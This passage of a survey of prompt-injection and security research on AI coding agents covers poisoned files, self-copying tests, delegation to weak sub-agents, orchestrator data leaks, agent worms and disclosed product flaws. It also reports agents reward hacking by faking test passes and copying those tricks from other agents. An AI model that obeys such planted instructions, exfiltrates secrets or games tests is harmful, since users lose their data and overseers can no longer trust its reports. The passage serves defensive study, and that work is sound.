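The agents did not always tell the developer about the advice. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages. In one case it explained that it had left out extra checks because of instructions in CLAUDE.md and warned that a malformed input could cause trouble. The models in OpenCode mostly mentioned the file only in their reasoning, which a developer may never read. An agent's suspicion of the file is not good evidence that its code is safe. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called the file adversarial and decided to disregard it, but still wrote insecure code. Without the file, its code had been secure.

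An attack can also persist in the project itself. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues used the hostile error message to instruct the agent to create a new test containing the same instruction. A fresh agent with no shared history ran that test, followed the instruction and created another one. With each of the three models they tried, the instruction passed through five agents in a row. The experiment shows that such a chain is possible, but it didn't measure how often one would occur in a project where people review new tests.

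### Longer runs

A longer run gives hostile text more chances to reach the agent, and the agent more chances to notice it. Separating these effects would require an experiment that varies only the number of turns. Zhu and colleagues didn't do this, but they compared two runs on the same repository, a collection of keyboard firmware. With the normal request, the agent made 52 tool calls, ran six test commands and set off the hidden script. With a terse request, it made 37 calls, ran two test commands and stopped before reaching the script.

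They use this pair to argue that terse requests were safer because the agent did less. Elsewhere in the paper they give the opposite explanation, that a vague request makes the agent explore more and so discover the poisoned file. Their figures fit the first explanation better. Agents given terse requests warned the user slightly less often than those given normal ones (10.6% against 11.8%), whereas agents that were discovering the attack would have warned more often. Still, two runs are only an illustration, and an agent that does less may also leave the work unfinished.

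An attacker can also make a run longer. One of the ten actions in the error-message experiments was to keep rebuilding and retesting the application until the agent had made 100 attempts, with each failure described as expected. An ordinary run used about 6,000 tokens on average, and a successful attack used about 12 million. mini-swe-agent had no step limit, so a harness with one would use fewer tokens. The attack also worked in 46.7% of runs on Codex and 80.0% on Claude Code.

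An attacker can also use several turns to proceed in stages. In another test, the hostile service first asked for the machine's network address, then for more details of its network and finally for a credential. It sent each request only after the previous one had worked. All three models completed all three stages in each of their 15 runs. A README can't adapt like this because its text is written before the agent acts.

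### Why the rates differ so widely

A success rate applies to one combination of model, harness, attack, target and scoring method, and changing any of these can change the rate severalfold.

Success rates varied between models even within one harness. In OpenCode, the attack with renamed variables worked 5% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 75% on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. The researchers made separate files for each model, so differences between the files may explain some of the gap.

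The same model can be easier or harder to attack depending on its harness. Li and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both OpenClaw and Claude Code. On the 60 cases with a poisoned instruction file or skill already in place, the attack succeeded 80% of the time in OpenClaw and 22% in Claude Code. Part of the gap exists because the researchers had selected attacks that worked on OpenClaw. Claude Code also completed fewer of the real tasks, 50% compared with 85% in OpenClaw. A commercial coding product isn't always safer. With GPT-5.4, the same attacks succeeded 52% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Codex.

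Attackers who put in more effort can succeed far more often. On tasks that call for pandas, a Python package for data analysis, a hand-written text made one 30-billion-parameter model import the malicious package 1% of the time. Twenty rounds of automated improvement raised that rate to 99%. Averaged over all five models and packages, the rate rose from 15% to 79%. An experiment that tries only one obvious text can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

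A frequently repeated claim is that adaptive attacks, which are designed to get past a particular defence, succeed more than 85% of the time. The figure appears in Maloyan and Namiot's literature review and summarises studies of various models and defences, so it isn't a measured rate for Codex, Claude Code or any other particular agent. The comparison of hand-written and improved texts is better evidence of what an attacker gains by effort, because it kept the models, harness and tasks the same.

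The remaining differences come from what the researchers count as success and how they choose their attacks.

| Experiment | What counts as success | How the researchers chose the attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues | A fake secret reaches a server | The same two ways of hiding a script in every repository |
| Fu and colleagues | The agent carries out a specified action | One text per action, with three rewritten later |
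| Li and colleagues | A file or record ends up as the attacker wants | Attacks that had worked on another agent |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | The code fails a security test | Two files per weakness, used on all its tasks |
| Chang and colleagues | A scanner finds the target flaw | Files that had produced the flaw in a trial |
| Wang and colleagues | The program imports or runs the wrong package | The best text from an automated search |

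An attack's measured success rate can depend on which runs are counted. When Codex ran on Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model from Nvidia, the attack using renamed variables succeeded in 11% of all attempts but in 55% of those that the scanner could read, because most of the files the model wrote were too broken to analyse. Counting broken code as a successful defence gives the lower rate, while excluding it leaves only a minority of the attempts.

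These rates can't simply be used in the earlier formula as the share of attacks that an agent obeys in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote, selected or improved the attacks, and real attackers may be lazier or more skilful. Replaying attacks found on GitHub avoids that problem but leaves out attacks nobody has noticed. The experiments are better suited to comparisons in which only one thing changes, such as how often an agent obeys the same words in a document and in an error message.

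## Experiments that attack or corrupt groups of agents

In the earlier payment library example, the orchestrator trusted its sub-agent's report on a hostile page. In a workshop paper, *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested something similar in Claude Code and Codex. Both are coding products, but the agents' task was to look up invented facts in a folder of documents rather than to write code.

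### A forged record and a weaker reader

Each of the 180 questions is about a short fictional text and has two possible answers. In one text, Kessa Lorn designed the Velra compact and Kessa Cole surveyed a nearby road, and the question is who designed the compact. One file in the folder contains the genuine record, and the researchers add a forgery that supports the wrong answer. A careful reader can detect most of the forgeries because the forged file has an earlier date than the record it claims to correct and lacks the catalogue line that every genuine record has.

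In one condition, a strong model searched the folder itself. In another, it had to answer from a weaker sub-agent's report of its search. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 delegated to Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers removed Opus 5's file tools to prevent it from searching. Codex has no setting for removing those tools, so the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to delegate to GPT-5.6 Terra and checked each run. The table shows the number of questions, out of 180, on which the system accepted the forgery. A dash means the researchers didn't run that condition.

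| Product | Forgery | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Strong model with weak sub-agent | Strong model with equal sub-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Note from a senior archivist | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Five documents combining several tactics | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code | Correction notice without the two signs | 175 | – | 173 | – |
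| Codex | Note from a senior archivist | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex | Five documents combining several tactics | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex | Correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | Correction notice without the two signs | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | Several sources repeating the false claim | 0 | – | 0 | – |

With the archivist's note, delegation clearly did harm when the sub-agent was a weaker model, but not when it was equally strong. Delegation also caused no errors when the folder contained no forgery. Results were similar in a small harness that Wang and Mannby wrote, where strong models accepted a forgery in 553 of 900 trials with weaker sub-agents, compared with 11 of 540 when the sub-agent was the same model.

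In the paper's headline comparison, strong models reading alone accepted a forgery only twice in 1,080 trials, but those trials cover only forgeries that the strong model almost always catches. Across all the conditions in the paper's main results, strong models reading alone accepted 686 forgeries in 2,340 trials, or 29%. Delegation could do little further harm in Codex on the correction notice, because GPT-5.6 Sol already accepted it 172 times without a sub-agent. Wang and Mannby acknowledge that delegation does damage only when the strong model would have caught a forgery that the weaker one misses.

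Claude Code records what the sub-agent reported, so the researchers could look for where the failure occurred. With the five-document forgery, Opus 5 noticed the missing catalogue information in all 180 runs when it read the files itself. Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in only 96 of its 180 reports. When the report left it out, Opus 5 accepted the false answer 64% of the time. It also accepted the false answer in 22% of the runs where the report included the information, so the orchestrator contributed to the failures too. With the archivist's note, most reports also omitted the warning, but this made no clear difference to the answers.

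Another possible cause is that an orchestrator stops checking once it has a report. Opus 5 took 6.3 turns on average when it did the searching itself and 3.2 when it delegated. Wang and Mannby treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they didn't test the effect of making the orchestrator check one original record.

The hypothesis would explain why, according to the paper, the attack did not transfer to a code repository, where an agent can verify a claim with a single text search. The paper gives no figures for that test, though it is the one closest to ordinary coding. An agent can check a false statement about what a function returns by opening or running the function, but it has a harder time checking a claim about why the maintainers rejected an earlier fix. In small tests with an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, systems with a weak sub-agent accepted the forgery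 on 8 to 14 of 20 questions, while the strong model alone never did.

The attack also caused only wrong answers. When the planted file contained an explicit instruction to automated readers, the agents resisted it in every test. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a weak sub-agent would make Opus 5 steal a key. It also doesn't show how often the products would delegate to a weaker model without being told to, because the researchers required it.

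### Is a group only as safe as its weakest agent?

The paper's title doesn't quite fit its results. With the archivist's note, the group did about as badly as the weak model alone in Claude Code, and somewhat better than it in Codex. With the five documents, the group accepted 75 forgeries, compared with 136 for Haiku 4.5 alone and 1 for Opus 5 alone. It failed on 57 of the 136 questions that Haiku 4.5 had failed alone, which is the number expected by chance if the two sets of errors were unrelated, so the group wasn't simply repeating the weak model's mistakes. One reason may be that the sub-agent had a different job, summarising the files instead of choosing between two answers.

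Which agent is weakest also depends on the kind of attack. In simulated conversations without real files, Wang and Mannby compared how 18 models reacted to a forged document and to another agent's unsupported claim. GPT-5.6 Sol switched to the wrong answer every time for the document and never for the claim. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, switched 8% of the time for the document and 51% for the claim. Across all 18 models, those that switched less often for one attack tended to switch more often for the other (rank correlation −0.76).

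In another simulation, a hostile agent misled a worker model, which then wrote a report for a stronger model. Five strong models repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. They made no errors when they also received the original source. A single agent given only the false report would probably do no better, so the errors reflect the missing source more than a weakness of groups.

Adding an agent can also make a system safer. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (2025) examines teams in which an attacker inserts malicious code after the coding agent has finished. The attack always succeeds against a coder working alone. With GPT-4.1-mini, adding a tester only reduced the success rate to 92%. Adding a reviewer as well reduced it to 1.4%, or 6.7% when the attacker tried again in later rounds. With the older models Code Llama and Mistral,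 about 95% of attacks still succeeded.

One strong reviewer can protect a team from a weak coder because it sees the code and can reject it. A strong orchestrator that sees only a weak reader's report can't judge the evidence behind it. Whether a weak member endangers the group therefore depends on whether another member can see the same material and stop the work.

### Reward hacking that spreads between coding agents

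Coding agents can corrupt each other with no attacker present. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which an agent passes the tests without doing the task. For example, the agent may end the test program early with a signal that means success, or add a settings file that makes the test report show failures as passes.

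Researchers deliberately trained two small open-weight models to cheat on the tests that check their code. The training began with documents about how the testing software works, then moved to programming problems, where the models received a reward whenever they passed tests that could be fooled. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly learned to fool the tests with a settings file, and Gemma 3 12B mostly learned to end the test early.

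Models without this training then worked alongside the trained ones. In one setup, they received as examples up to ten passing programs that a trained model had written for other problems. In another, they could revise their work after seeing why it had failed the tests. In a third, they received a plan from the trained model instead of code. A solution counted as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the easily fooled tests and failed a stricter check. The table gives results with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as the trained model, and its first two columns are for runs with ten examples.

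| Model | Hacked after seeing examples | Hacked during revision | Hacked after receiving a plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 36.7% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% | Not tested |

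The revision column covers only problems on which the first attempt failed, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Even so, GPT-5.5 almost never copied the trick on its first attempt but used it when revising in a quarter of those harder cases. Testing only first attempts would have missed this. Plans from an untrained version of the same small model led to almost no hacks, so the behaviour came from the trained version.

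In this experiment, strong models took up a bad practice from much weaker ones, and having the original code in front of them didn't protect them. In the forged-record experiment, a strong model instead received bad information.

Hu and colleagues then built chains in which each agent used the previous agent's passing programs as examples. Only the first agent saw code from the trained source. Let $x_t$ be the share of hacks among the passing programs at step $t$. When that share is small,

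$$x_{t+1} \approx R\,x_t, \qquad R = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of examples, $\theta_1$ is the chance that an agent hacks when exactly one of its examples is a hack, and $u_0$ is its success rate when none is. An agent sees a hacked example with probability about $k x_t$ and then copies the trick with probability $\theta_1$. Dividing by $u_0$ accounts for the honest solutions that make up most of the programs passed on. Hacks spread if $R$ is above 1 and die out if it is below 1.

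Suppose each agent gets five examples and, when one of them is hacked, copies it 5% of the time. If the agents can solve half of the problems honestly, $R$ is 0.5 and the hacks die out. If they can solve only a tenth, $R$ is 2.5 and the hacks spread, at least while they are still rare. The same group of agents could therefore spread hacks only when the work is hard.

The experiments broadly followed this pattern. Over the full set of tasks, honest solutions usually diluted the hacks. On tasks that a model solved no more than half the time, some chains kept hacking after the trained source model was gone. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains, the early-exit trick became more common with each step, and comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. GPT-5.5 used the trick in 4% to 5% of the cases it revised when the examples came from the original Gemma model, and in 25% to 30% when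 they came from the Gemini agent at the sixth step.

Reward hacking can also change how a group divides its work. Several orchestrators chose the trained model more often than an untrained copy, probably because they could see its record of passed tests. Even an orchestrator that never hacks can make this choice. When a model combined the solutions of four agents, it almost never delivered a hack if an honest solution had also passed the tests, but some models did if only the hack had passed.

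The increase along a chain and the orchestrators' preference for the hacking agent require a group. The copying alone isn't evidence of a danger specific to groups, because a single agent might copy the same trick from code already in its repository. It is unknown how often such a chain would begin in practice, since the researchers trained the sources to hack and used tests that were easy to fool.

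### Leaks through an orchestrator

Most other experiments on groups of agents use office or personal assistants. The attack success rates don't apply directly to coding agents, but these assistants often pass work to each other in a similar way.

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built an office system in which an orchestrator answers employees' questions. One sub-agent queries a database, and another sends emails. The database has a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. The database sub-agent can read the private table only when a privileged user is asking. The attacker lacks this privilege but can put text in the public table, for example as part of a department's name.

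When a privileged user asks an ordinary question, the database agent may read the attacker's text, fetch the private numbers and return them to the orchestrator with a request to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator passes the request to the email agent, which sends the numbers. Giving database access and email to separate sub-agents split up the lethal trifecta, but it didn't prevent the theft because the orchestrator connected the two.

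The researchers ran this attack 3,000 times with each of five models from 2025. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the attack succeeded once in every 4 to 9 queries, depending on the size of the database and how much the attacker knew about it. The range was 9 to 20 queries for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17 to 56 for GPT-4.1. The attack succeeded once in 3,000 runs with o4-mini and never with Claude Sonnet 4.

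Naik and colleagues also mixed the most and least vulnerable models, which tests the weakest-agent claim more directly. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the sub-agents, the attack succeeded once in 6 to 16 queries, not much less often than when every agent was GPT-4.1-mini. With the roles reversed, it failed completely in four of six settings and succeeded at most once in 84 queries in the others. The two groups were therefore not equally safe, even though they had the same weakest member. GPT-4.1-mini did more harm as the sub-agent reading the attacker's text, partly because it reworded that text so that the orchestrator no longer detected anything suspicious.

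The database agent was also tested without an orchestrator, to compare one agent with several. It couldn't send email, so the attacker's goal was to make it copy the private data into the public table. Adding an orchestrator raised the rate at which GPT-4.1 complied with the attack from about one in 200 queries to about one in 50. Claude Sonnet 4 never complied alone, but with an orchestrator it complied in up to one in 78 queries. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the orchestrator made little difference on the smallest database and slightly reduced the rate on the larger ones. A model's behavior as a single agent therefore doesn't reliably predict its behavior in a group.

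*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that, in a system of six agents, attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time and attacks that manipulated the orchestrator succeeded 28%. One attack manipulated the orchestrator into assigning work subject to compliance rules to a code agent that lacked the necessary safeguards.

### What a new sub-agent inherits

An orchestrator can also pass hostile text to its sub-agents when it starts them. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) assumed that an attacker had already misled one agent and examined what the attacker could then do. They mainly studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can give a new sub-agent a copy of its parent's whole conversation.

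Researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". The main agent then started a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When the researchers sent the sub-agent a message containing "popcorn", it read out the file. The rule was harmless, but a hostile instruction in the main agent's history could reach a sub-agent in the same way.

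If the user finds the hostile text and removes it from the main agent's history, sub-agents that are already running still have their copies. Cai and colleagues infer this from OpenClaw's design and don't test it with hostile text. They demonstrate the problem of outdated information with a shared file, which one agent checked and marked as safe while another agent changed it. Ordinary programs can make the same mistake when they share a file without coordinating.

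The other two demonstrations concern what sub-agents are allowed to do. In one, a sub-agent followed a request to run a program disguised as an audio file and set it to start whenever the user logged in. A single agent with a shell could have done the same. OpenClaw gives sub-agents almost all of its tools by default, whatever their task. In the other, a sub-agent reporting the price of Bitcoin stopped a second sub-agent that was tracking it, although it hadn't started that agent and had no authority over it. This second demonstration requires a group of agents, and an attacker could use the same method to stop an agent that looks for attacks.

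All four are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often the attacks succeed. The same weaknesses appeared with five other models, which suggests that the cause is OpenClaw rather than a particular model. Hermes and another framework, Agent Zero, give each sub-agent a narrower starting prompt, so a hostile instruction reaches the sub-agent only if the parent includes it. Cai and colleagues didn't test coding products, although Codex can also copy its history to a sub-agent.

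### Instructions that copy themselves

A hostile text that tells each agent to pass it on can spread like a computer worm. An early example, Morris II, spread between AI email assistants. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. An infected agent persuades a second agent to add the text to its own instruction file. The second agent then carries out the attacker's command in every session and passes the text on whenever it talks to other agents.

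The main experiment had 2,250 trials with five models. A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the text, ran the harmless test command after a restart and repeated the text in a later conversation. The overall success rate was 63%, with models ranging from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5. Spreading through a recommended skill worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for a direct message and 51% for a web link. The infected agent could make up to three attempts, each with up to eight conversation turns. On the first attempt, the rates were between 22% and 62%.

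Persuading one agent to save a hostile instruction is the kind of attack the previous section described. In a group, the instruction can also spread to other agents. In separate tests with a limit of five steps, instructions spread an average of 4.8 steps through skills and 4.1 through web links, but only 3.0 when each agent had to write out the text itself. The wording became vaguer and less commanding with each copy. For example, an order from a coordinator could turn into a suggestion from a peer.

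Preventing agents from running the harmful command doesn't necessarily stop the text from spreading. Kimi K2.5 saved the text in 65% of trials, ran the command in 48% and passed the text on in 55%, so some agents that refused to run the command still passed the text to others.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate how an infection would spread among 40,000 connected OpenClaw agents. They assume that each infected agent meets five others per round, which at the measured success rates gives between 2.0 and 4.2 new infections per infected agent in the first round. If owners clean up 5% of infections per round, the calculation ends with about 95% of agents infected, even with the most resistant model. The number of contacts and the cleanup rate are assumptions rather than experimental results. The calculation also gives every agent the same model and settings, and real networks probably contain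 many agents that rarely contact unfamiliar agents. The experiments included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) reports infections that passed through three agents, including chains between different frameworks. One infected agent with few permissions passed the attacker's instructions to another that could run shell commands. The second agent followed them, giving the attacker abilities that the first agent didn't have. Zha and Wang withhold the names of the frameworks while the makers work on fixes. They report 100% success with two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but don't give the number of trials.

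The closest result for coding agents is the chain of self-copying tests in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Those agents never exchanged messages, so a hostile instruction can spread between agents through a project even if only one agent works on it at a time.

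## Security flaws found in coding products

Fu and colleagues' self-copying tests spread through a small application that they had built. Other researchers look for flaws in products that developers install. They find an attack that works on a released version, demonstrate it on a machine they control and tell the vendor privately. They publish after the vendor fixes the flaw or disputes that it is one.

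A working demonstration proves that an attack was possible in the version tested, but not that anyone used it. It also doesn't show how often the attack succeeds, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts. The number of published flaws depends partly on where researchers look, so a product may have many simply because it is popular. Many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe, so a fix or advisory from the product's vendor is useful confirmation. So is a CVE number, which identifies a known vulnerability in a public catalogue.

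### GhostApproval and the wrong file name

A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so a program that writes to the link changes the other file. Suppose an attacker's copy of the shop's code contains a link that looks like a settings file but points to the list of keys that can log in to the developer's machine. The README tells newcomers to add a line to the settings, and that line is the attacker's key. The agent asks to edit the settings file, the developer agrees, and the agent adds the key to the list, which lets the attacker log in.

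*GhostApproval*, published by the cloud-security company Wiz in July 2026, reports that six products were vulnerable to attacks of this kind. Security researchers have known about the trick for decades. The products differed in what they showed the user.

| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Rejected the report, though newer versions warn the user |
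| Cursor | A proposed edit with the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Fixed on 22 May |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo option after the change | Fixed on 27 May |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the change | Acknowledged the report, no fix announced |
| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged the report, no fix announced |

Windsurf and Amazon Q Developer only let the user undo a change after it had been made, which is too late if the attacker has already logged in. Augment also read files through links that led outside the project. When Wiz asked Augment about cloud keys in the project, it displayed a fake key from one of those outside files.

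SecurityWeek notes that Wiz belongs to Google, one of the three vendors that Wiz credits with a prompt fix. But Amazon and Cursor also fixed the flaw and gave it CVE numbers, so Wiz's report isn't the only evidence for it. A related flaw in Microsoft's VS Code editor worked without a link. In *RCE in VS Code Copilot Chat*, ahacker1 reports that the confirmation step for moving a file checked its original location but not its destination.

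### Who is responsible for a misleading prompt?

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report the day after receiving it. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a directory before it starts work there, and the user in Wiz's scenario had said yes and then approved the edit. Anthropic therefore considered the attack outside its threat model, the list of dangers a product is meant to withstand.

There is a good case for drawing the line there. A hostile project can do harm in many ways that an accurate file name wouldn't reveal, including through scripts hidden in its tests, like those Zhu and colleagues planted. If vendors had to detect every deception in a project, their duty would have no clear limit, and users might take the absence of a warning as proof of safety. Asking whether the user trusts the project gives vendors and users a clear rule.

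Wiz argues that approval means little when the prompt leaves out what the user is approving. Someone who trusts the shop's directory hasn't agreed to changes elsewhere on the machine. The harness can easily look up a link's real target before showing the prompt, while the user sees only the name displayed there. In Wiz's test, Claude Code's reasoning identified the file as a link to a settings file, but the prompt left this out. Wiz notes that Google, Amazon and Cursor all treated the behaviour as a vulnerability, though it doesn't claim to have settled the question.

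Wiz's argument is stronger for files outside the trusted directory, because neither of the user's two approvals covered the actual change. Anthropic's is more convincing when the harm stays inside the directory.

Wiz found that Claude Code versions from 2.1.173 onward look up the link's target and warn before writing to sensitive files, as Wiz had wanted. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that the warning had been in the product since version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. It attributed the change to an internal review. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. Either the early warning didn't cover this case or one of the accounts is wrong. Wiz published both without resolving the conflict.

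Other vendors have also disclaimed responsibility once a user trusts a directory. In February, researchers reported that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI keep trusting a project after its settings change. All three vendors closed the report without a fix, according to Antunovic in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. If the shop's developer trusted the project in January, a contributor's change in March could make the agent start a new program without asking again, even though the developer had approved only the earlier version. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, the researchers' own account, describes an easy remedy for Codex, which already computes a fingerprint of the project's settings and could ask again when the fingerprint changes.

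### CI agents that a stranger can reach

When a stranger's issue starts a CI agent, there may be no user to approve what the agent does. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He had tested each agent on its vendor's own repository with default settings. Witts (2026) explains in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that this prevented the vendors from blaming a user's configuration.

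Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, which packages the agent for GitHub's automation. Anthropic fixed each flaw before Meged found the next. The first got past 23 checks on commands. One check accepted a git option as harmless text, but git treated it as the location of a program to run. After Anthropic removed the agent's shell, Meged got secrets out through commands for reading data that the agent could use without approval, and later through the public download counts on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

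MITRE's catalogue entry *Claude Code* (2026) describes the last of these flaws, CVE-2026-54316. Claude Code's web tool was approved in advance to fetch any page on Hugging Face without asking the user, even when the user had restricted the agent's tools. Hugging Face publicly counts the requests for a file, so an attacker who controlled which files the agent requested could encode a secret in the counts and read it from the site. Although the agent only downloaded files, it had a way to send data out, which is the third part of Willison's lethal trifecta. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163.

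Estimates of the flaw's severity vary widely. The catalogue entry rates it 6.0 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* gives it 5.3 and lists a score of 9.1 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The government's score is based on an attack that is easy, requires nothing from a user and lets the attacker alter data. The other two scores are based on the flaw only leaking data, which fits its description better. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 23 June, six weeks before Meged's talk.

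Gemini CLI's harness removed secrets from the environment of the programs it started, but those programs could still read the secrets from the parent process. Google rated the flaw 10 and redesigned how the agent decides what to trust. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* describes a hostile settings file that could run commands before Gemini CLI's sandbox had started, a flaw that affected versions before 0.39.1.

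Codex ran twice in OpenAI's workflow, the second time with more privileges, and both runs used the same folder. An attacker could get the first run to write instructions into the project's instruction file, which the second run then loaded as trusted guidance. OpenAI now keeps the two runs in separate jobs. Li and colleagues tested the same two-step attack, but here the later session came moments after the first and had more privileges. According to Witts, the vendors have patched all the flaws Meged found. PointGuard AI reports that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Meged disclosed them.

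The researcher Aonan Guan attacked CI agents in this way before Meged did. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* describes Guan's technique, "Comment and Control". The attacker writes instructions in an issue, a comment or a pull request title, and the agent puts the secret in a comment or a commit. Blocking connections to unknown sites wouldn't stop this, because GitHub both delivers the instructions and carries the secret back. BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* gives a timeline from October 2025 to March 2026, in which Anthropic and GitHub deployed fixes and the three vendors paid bounties of $100 to $1,337.

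Microsoft (2026) found another gap in Claude Code's GitHub Action. The harness hid secrets from shell commands but not from the file-reading tool, which could retrieve the key for Anthropic's service. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) reports a flaw that could have exposed any repository using the same workflow, including Anthropic's. RyotaK adds that attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfiguration behind it.

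### Plugin4Shell and the reviewed version

A plugin adds skills, tools or other extensions to an agent. A marketplace can pin a plugin to a reviewed version by recording that version's commit identifier, a long code that git computes from the contents. If the owner later changes the repository, users should keep getting the reviewed code until somebody approves a newer version.

In May 2026 the security company AIR found that four coding agents requested the pinned version of a plugin without checking that they had received it. The owner of the plugin's repository could make git deliver other code instead, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. In Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, git could confuse the commit identifier with a label the owner had chosen. Gemini CLI had a different flaw with the same result.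 Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so malicious code could reach an installed plugin without any action by the user.

The attacker needs control of a plugin's repository. They could publish a useful plugin and change it after the review, or take over one that people already use. AIR considers the whole chain proven because it had shown in separate research that people hijack skills in marketplaces. But those hijackings didn't use Plugin4Shell, so they show that an attacker could gain the control needed, but not that anyone has carried out this attack.

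Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code with version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex with version 0.146.0. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings in September. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replied that its platform doesn't allow the misleading labels. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. GitHub's ban on the labels therefore covers plugins stored on GitHub but doesn't protect a company that keeps its plugins on another server. On 6 October, Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) still described the flaw as only partly fixed.

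Google has retired Gemini CLI, doesn't plan to fix it, and advises users to switch to Antigravity. Antigravity has no pinning, so it can't have this flaw. But unless it controls plugin changes in some other way, its users also lack the protection that pinning was supposed to give.

AIR says no marketplace can guarantee this protection, because git runs on the user's machine. The agent can fix this by comparing the identifier of the code it received with the one it asked for.

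### When the agent reviews hostile code

In July, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute showed that ordinary-looking text in a hostile project could lead Claude Code and Codex, each in auto mode, to run a malicious program as part of a security review the user had requested. The Hacker News (2026) describes the setups as standard installations with auto mode switched on. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that an attack developed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked, unchanged, on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf repeated the attack many times but give no success rate.

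The result matters for security review because people often request a review before they know whether the code is safe. Anthropic's defence in the GhostApproval dispute depended on the user having trusted the directory, but a reviewer can't honestly vouch for a directory they haven't checked. The risk is greater when the agent runs unattended. If the shop had a CI agent check each new version of its payment library for signs of a supply-chain attack, a malicious version would go straight to an agent that can run commands, possibly before any developer had installed it.

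Asking the agent first whether a project is dangerous isn't a reliable check. When Milanov and Khlaaf asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the project contained any prompt injections, neither model found them. In some runs, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 detected something inconsistent in the program but ran it anyway. A person who approved every command might do better, but the brief cites approval fatigue and argues that requiring constant approval defeats the purpose of automated review.

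Milanov and Khlaaf also doubt that a sandbox is enough, since an attacker who can run code inside it may find a way out. They cite two earlier flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox. But they didn't try to escape a sandbox themselves, so their demonstration is no evidence against reviewing code in a disposable container that holds no secrets.

The brief recommends that organisations with safety-critical work let no agent read untrusted material if that agent can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems. It recommends the same for any agent whose output informs security decisions, which would rule out AI security review of outside code. The demonstration supports the first recommendation better than the second. An agent that could only read files couldn't have run the program, although it might still have reported that the project was safe.

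The brief also urges US policymakers to reconsider their push for defensive AI, arguing that agents may create more openings for attackers than they close. A demonstration can show that agents create openings, but not how this harm compares with the benefit of using them for defense. As evidence of the benefit, the best agent on CWE-bench repaired about two-thirds of the planted flaws. No experiment has measured the harm and the benefit on the same scale.

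The attack was outside the scope of both companies' disclosure policies, but the institute informed the companies anyway. The institute's brief does not name a version that prevents the attack.

### Failures of the model and failures of the harness

Changing one part at a time helps to sort these flaws. The second column of the table covers the case where the model ignores every hostile instruction, and the third covers the case where the harness does exactly what its designers intended.

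| Finding | With a model that ignores hostile text | With a harness that works as intended |
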